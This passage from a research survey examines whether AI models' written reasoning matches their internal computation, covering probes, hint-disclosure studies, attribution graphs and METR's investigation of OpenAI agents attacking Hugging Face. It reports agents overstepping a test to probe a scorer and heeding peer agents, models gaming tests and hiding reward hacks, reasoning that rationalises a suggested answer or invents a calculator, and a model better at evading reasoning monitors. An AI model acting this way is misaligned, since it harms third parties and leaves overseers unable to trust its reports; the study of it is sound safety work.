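"alpha.log is locked"  →  "don't touch it"  →  next command
```

Swapping the whole trace shows that the text affects the command. Editing the statement about the lock after the model has written its plan doesn't test whether that statement affects the plan, because the old plan remains in the text. The model would have to write the rest of its reasoning again after the edit, as with the verdicts left behind by deleted search branches. The edits also missed some statements, such as "it's unlocked", so parts of the original description may have remained.

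### Asking the agent about the state

An investigator could instead draw a diagram from the agent's answers to questions about the locks. When Qwen3-8B had no new reasoning, its answers distinguished locked from unlocked files almost perfectly (a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance) if the last written value was still correct. If later events had reversed that value, the score fell to 0.28 because the model mostly answered with the outdated value.

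Even a correct answer did not reliably predict the action. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations involving log files, and in 106 of them the file's last written value was "locked" and was still correct. Patching also showed that, in the middle layers, the answer depended mostly on activations at the question, which is absent when the agent chooses a command, while the command depended more on activations at the earlier history.

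Mouseli and Moayedi found a related problem with probes. They trained one that predicted the lock's state almost perfectly from the activations at the last token of the question, but patching along the probe's direction produced at most 2% of the difference in the answer between a locked and an unlocked history. The lock's state was also decodable along a direction computed from average differences between matched histories, and patching along that direction had roughly the same effect as patching the whole activation.

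### An old plan and a new one

An agent's current reasoning can affect its actions even when the agent ignores a plan it wrote earlier. Mouseli and Moayedi provide good evidence that current reasoning affects actions in their file task. Mehta and Datta's results are compatible with agents ignoring earlier plans but don't establish that they do. The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and neither changed an agent's initial plan to see whether its later actions changed too.

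An old plan could also affect an action through newer text:

```
initial plan  →  thought at step 1  →  thought at step 2  →  action at step 2
```

If this is how the agent works, deleting the initial plan just before step 2 might change nothing, even though starting with a different plan would have changed the action. In the file task, Qwen3-8B did almost as well when the researchers deleted all its earlier reasoning, so it usually didn't need a chain like this. An agent that has to search a house in a planned order might need one.

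A better test would start with two equally good plans, such as searching the cupboards before the drawers or the reverse. Researchers could swap the plans at the start and see whether the agent searched in a different order. They could also swap them halfway through, either keeping or deleting the thoughts the agent had written since the original plan. If the late swap changed the agent's behavior only when those thoughts were deleted, the agent had probably been relying on its newer text, with the original plan as a backup.

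Without a test like this, the initial plan is best treated as a prediction of what the agent will do. A diagram of why the agent took its eighth action should start with the reasoning it wrote at that step, and include an arrow from the original plan only if separate evidence supports it.

### Inferring a motive from transcripts

After a real incident, investigators may have only a record of what the agents wrote and did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined an incident from July 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

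The investigators inferred this from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared, and what the agents already knew. Many agents were confident that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and they had found another way to produce the answers the test expected. But they believed, apparently wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. Information about the scorer might have helped them with that problem, but an answer key would have helped little.

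This resembles goal inference from behaviour, with the agents' written beliefs as extra evidence. The explanation is plausible, but other motives may have contributed. METR says the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers" and may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One coordinating agent also hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to attack in the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, which fits this motive, but its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. A single goal tree for the whole group could therefore be wrong about individual agents.

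The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, because there was too much text for people to read in the time available. These analysis agents used GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack used the same model, and the other 95% or so used an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not run. METR found that the analysis agents often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and warns that this may have made its account of the attacking agents' reasoning too charitable.

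Running the model would have let them change a possible motive and see whether the behaviour changed. Aditya and Gerson did this in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, where they asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's documents showed that its main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority, and the model sometimes added a warning to the email. The researchers listed possible motives from the model's reasoning, then edited the prompt and documents to test them.

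Removing the ethical content reduced the share of runs with a warning from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. But the model cited another motive more often than ethics, so ranking motives by how often it cited them would have given the wrong order. The share fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible motives together, which suggests that more than one was involved.

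Investigators could run a similar test on the OpenAI agents in an isolated copy of the environment, giving some agents a complete description of a scorer that reads transcripts. If the agents had been attacking to find out how the scorer worked, they should stop, but if they wanted answer keys, they should continue. In other runs, investigators could remove the requests from fellow agents to see how much those mattered. They would also have to check that each change affected only the intended motive, which Aditya and Gerson identify as a major difficulty with this method. For instance, a detailed description of the scorer might also discourage an attack by making cheating seem more likely to be caught.

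According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. This could help show where a motive came from and whether it affected the agents' actions.

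## Planted causes and self-reports: cases where the stated reasoning was checked against the mechanism

In an experiment, researchers can plant a cause themselves. They add a hint to a question, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning trace. If it doesn't, the trace leaves out something that affected the answer. After an incident, by contrast, investigators have to guess which motives or instructions might have mattered before they can test them.

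### Counting disclosures

Suppose a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions, then answers them again with an added line saying that a professor favours one of the wrong options. In 60 cases the model switches to the professor's option, and in 24 of those it mentions the professor in its trace. With these invented numbers, the disclosure rate is 40%:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the trace mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}} = \frac{24}{60}$$

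The other 140 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Some of the 60 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, since models don't always give the same answer twice. If the model also switched 12 times in total to the two wrong options the professor didn't favour, about 6 of the switches to the professor's option would probably have happened without the hint. If none of those 6 mentioned the professor, excluding them raises the rate to 24 out of 54, or 44%.

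The rate also doesn't penalize false alarms. A model that repeats the hint at the start of every trace scores 100%, even if it can't detect which hints affected it. Investigators could check for this by counting how often the model credits a hint that had no effect.

### From biased prompts to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased prompts towards particular answers, for example by attributing an answer to a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the biases systematically shifted the models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but did not appear in their stated reasoning.

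*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length, putting six types of hint into exam-style questions. (This is a different Chen from the one who studied four-in-a-row.) According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Cox and colleagues summarise the same study as finding disclosure in less than 20% of samples, so the overall figure apparently depends on how one combines the results. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

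Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026, on 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to it. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in each trace depended on the hint. By this measure, the models disclosed 69.7% of the hints overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only about 7% of the variation.

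Young also scored the same traces with a second method, which counted any trace containing certain keywords as a disclosure and sent the rest to three other language models. The two methods disagreed badly about some hints:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
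| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A model might write, "The professor says B, but let me work it out," and then argue its way to B. The keyword method counts this as disclosure because the text mentions the professor. A judge looking for reasoning that depends on the hint could reasonably decide it isn't disclosure, because the trace presents B as the model's own conclusion. Model rankings also differ between the methods. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the second method, with 98.9%, and seventh by the first, with 68.3%. Young did not compare either method with human labels.

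DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. For instance, the hint about the stolen answer key told the model to use the information, which probably made the model more likely to mention it. We therefore can't conclude that newer models are more open about their reasons.

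Disclosure may also depend on whether a hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Since Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, models might disclose helpful hints much less often than the table suggests.

In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of traces and never in the answer. The prompt asked the models to select one option and gave them no reason to list their influences, so Young goes too far in taking this as evidence that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. Still, a diagram drawn from the answer alone would usually lack the hint.

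### Contradictory answers without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might behave differently on ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization without planted hints. They asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes.

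One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. In one of them it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When the places were reversed, the correct answer was yes, but it answered no in 126 of 200 responses. One argument it gave this time was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

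A single contradiction could be an accident, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- its answers to all questions of that kind leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points;
- the question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

In the river example, accuracy was 99% on one question and 37% on the other, a difference of 62 percentage points. The pair counts if the model tends to answer no to such questions in general.

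Of the 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met the conditions for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. With a larger budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse. It sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no, whereas with the short budget it had often declined to answer.

In this design the investigators have to infer the hidden cause. They think the models have a bias towards yes or no for certain kinds of question and build an argument to fit it. But the wording may instead affect which facts a model recalls. For example, it might recall one release date for a film when the film comes first in the question and another when it comes second. Among models with enough contradictory pairs to compare, the argument changed but the facts didn't in a median of 18% of those pairs, which different recall can't explain.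 In a median of 52%, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that even these changes look selective, and their probes could partly detect the bias before the reasoning began, but the evidence for rationalization is weaker when only the facts changed.

A low rate is also only mildly reassuring. Arcuschin and colleagues say that the "behavioural faithfulness" they measure is necessary but not sufficient for a match with the internal computation. If a model computes both correct answers before it writes anything, the answers won't conflict, and the test will detect no unfaithfulness even if the written argument had little or nothing to do with them.

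### Carrying the one

Contradictory answers can show that a reasoning trace leaves something out, but not what the model did instead. Lindsey and colleagues compared a few of Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations with attribution graphs, which follow an output back through the features that contributed to it.

They asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method children learn at school. The graph showed two routes running side by side:

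```
described:   6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1   →   3 + 5 + 1 = 9   →   95

graph:       about 36 + about 60       →   near 92    ──┐

├─→   95
             ends in 6 + ends in 9     →   ends in 5  ──┘
```

The same features appeared whether the researchers presented the sum as a question or as a bare calculation. The researchers also edited the last-digit route while Haiku processed a journal citation, where it had to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year 1995. Replacing the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998.

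This is good evidence that Haiku looks up the last digit. It is weaker evidence that Haiku doesn't carry, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1, so the tens digit should stay the same whether or not Haiku carries. A more informative edit would make the last digits of 36 and 59 look like 1 and 2, which add to 3 with nothing to carry. A model that uses the school method should then write 83, while a model with two separate routes should write 93.

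The school method has no step that estimates the sum as "near 92", so Haiku's description is at least incomplete. But Haiku gave the description after the answer, and no one claims that the description produced the answer. Anthropic suggests in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to add. On this view, Haiku's account is a good description of how people add.

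### Working backward from the answer

The other case involves steps that Haiku wrote before its final answer. The problem required it to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply by 5. Haiku can't compute that cosine in its head, but the prompt said that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives the suggested answer when multiplied by 5. According to the graph, the 0.8 came from the suggestion:

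```
written:   cosine of 23423 is 0.8   →   multiply by 5   →   4

graph:     suggested answer is 4    →   divide by 5     →   write "0.8"
```

The evidence is stronger here than for addition, because two kinds of test agree. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Haiku became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer in the prompt, Haiku consistently produced a derivation that led to the new suggestion. This second test doesn't rely on features. For comparison, they gave Haiku a problem requiring the square root of 0.64. Haiku always worked out correctly that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever answer the prompt suggested, and the graph showed this computation.

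A search tree extracted from the cosine trace would contain the right numbers, but its main arrow would point the wrong way. The attribution graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the suggestion, because it takes the attention patterns as given.

When the prompt suggested no answer, Haiku wrote that it had found the cosine with a calculator. It had no calculator, so we know the claim is false without examining its computation. The graph also showed no sign of a real calculation, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it could have missed a calculation.

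These are all selected examples from one model, and the researchers already had a good idea of what they might find. The examples show that an internal graph can expose a misleading explanation, but not how often Haiku's explanations are misleading.

### Decoding the answer before the reasoning

Probes can cover many more questions than graphs can. Cox and colleagues could often predict a model's answer from its activations just before the model began to reason. Their other experiments show why this doesn't imply that the reasoning was a rationalization.

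One experiment took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed, so the models usually didn't need the text. A second experiment replaced the reasoning with a version containing a subtle mistake that implied the opposite answer. On a task that involved spotting anachronisms, early probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly (scores of 0.988 or more), yet the faulty reasoning changed between 52% and 78% of answers. The models therefore often abandoned an answer they had already formed when the text pointed the other way.

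A model can also settle on an answer early for the same reason it later writes down. In one question, a man speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model might register the mismatch as soon as it reads the sentence, then write that iPhones did not exist in 1945. A probe would detect the answer before the model wrote any reasoning, but the stated reason would still be the true one. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts of this kind, such as "impossible", rather than a stored choice between A and B.

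Steering gives more direct evidence of rationalization, but the results were often messier than the example in which a model described Lionel Messi as a basketball player. In a random sample of 200 traces where steering had produced a wrong answer, the judging model labeled 108 as incoherent, meaning they had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. It labeled 47 as inventing facts that supported the answer, and 40 as stating true premises but drawing the wrong conclusion. When it judged the same traces again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

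Other studies also find that reasoning can come after the decision and still be faithful, or be unfaithful without coming after the decision. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models rely heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignore it for others. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models tend to give the same answer with and without reasoning when they start with a strong belief, whereas unfaithful reasoning on its own is more common when the initial belief is weak. If so, a test that treats an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness will often flag the wrong questions.

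A single reading before the reasoning starts also can't show where the text diverges from the computation. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to follow the computation throughout the trace. At each token, they translate the activations in successive layers into words, and they train a classifier on how the concepts emerge, move between layers and reach the output. This could be more informative than an early probe, but the classifier needs examples already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so it can reproduce the mistakes of whatever test supplied the labels.

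### Omitted causes and false steps

Some researchers object that hint experiments measure the wrong thing. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues in its subtitle that reasoning "can be faithful without hint verbalization". Every explanation leaves something out, and a trace may contain only true statements that affected the answer but omit that a professor's opinion made the model more likely to choose option B.

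Omissions and false steps damage a goal tree in different ways. If the trace only omits the hint, the tree lacks a node, but its other nodes and arrows may be correct. If the trace contains a false step, as in Haiku's derivation of the cosine, the tree has an arrow with no counterpart in the model. The disclosure rate doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures only whether a trace credits the hint, not whether its other steps are true.

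The objection is only partly convincing for Young's experiment. The hints pointed to wrong answers, so a trace that argues for the hinted option without mentioning the hint probably contains an error in its argument. Some of these errors may be honest mistakes, and a few of the "wrong" answers may be right, since about 6.7% of the answer labels in one of the two question sets are incorrect. The objection also doesn't excuse false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes earlier tests in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint.

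False steps can also occur without a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a competition problem that asks for which positive integers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. The model found a solution for $n = 1$, tried a single set of numbers for $n = 2$, and wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger $n$. Its answer was correct, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step to be invalid. These shortcuts tend to recur on the same problems. When the researchers generated new responses to problems where such a shortcut had been confirmed, 65% contained one, compared with 18.8% in general.

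On the opposing side, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that written reasoning is not enough to interpret a model without further checks, such as activation patching or changes to the input. About a quarter of the papers it reviewed explicitly treated such reasoning as an interpretability technique. The two positions are largely compatible, because a trace can be faithful without naming every influence, even if a reader can't tell from the text alone that it is faithful.

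### When the model needs its reasoning

If a model can't find an answer without writing out its reasoning, it should be harder for it to write reasoning unrelated to that answer. This fits the early probes' low scores on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its answers were much harder to predict in advance than those of the other models, except on the anachronism task, and steering hardly changed its answers on any task. The steering result is weaker evidence than the low probe scores, because a different way of steering might have worked better. In Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, too, models trained to reason at length took fewer illogical shortcuts than comparable models without that training.

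However, a model may not need its reasoning, even on a difficult task, if it has another route to the answer. Haiku couldn't compute the cosine, but it didn't have to once the prompt suggested an answer. A planted hint also lets the model choose an option without solving the problem. Investigators can test whether the model has another route by removing the reasoning, as Cox and colleagues did, or by removing the hint.

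### Training models to disclose more

Developers can also train models to mention what influenced them. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a later study by Turpin and colleagues in which fine-tuning reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. They also cite Hase and Potts (2026), who trained models on altered versions of questions and improved monitoring accuracy by 35 percentage points.

These are large improvements, but such training might teach a model to mention anything that looks like a hint, without making it better at reporting what affected its answer. Counting how often the model mentions hints that had no effect would help distinguish these possibilities. Training for correct answers alone seems to do much less. Young reports that in Chen, Benton and colleagues' study, this training improved disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit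 flaws in their reward, they disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

More recent models don't necessarily disclose more. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's article *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

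Monitorability means roughly how well someone can detect misbehaviour from a trace, so it differs from faithfulness. A trace could misdescribe how the model solved an equation and still reveal that it was planning to cheat. OpenAI also says that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It says it has found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But a model that can selectively omit things from its reasoning when told to is a poor subject for a disclosure test, since a high score might reflect only what it included under that test's conditions. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on reading their reasoning.
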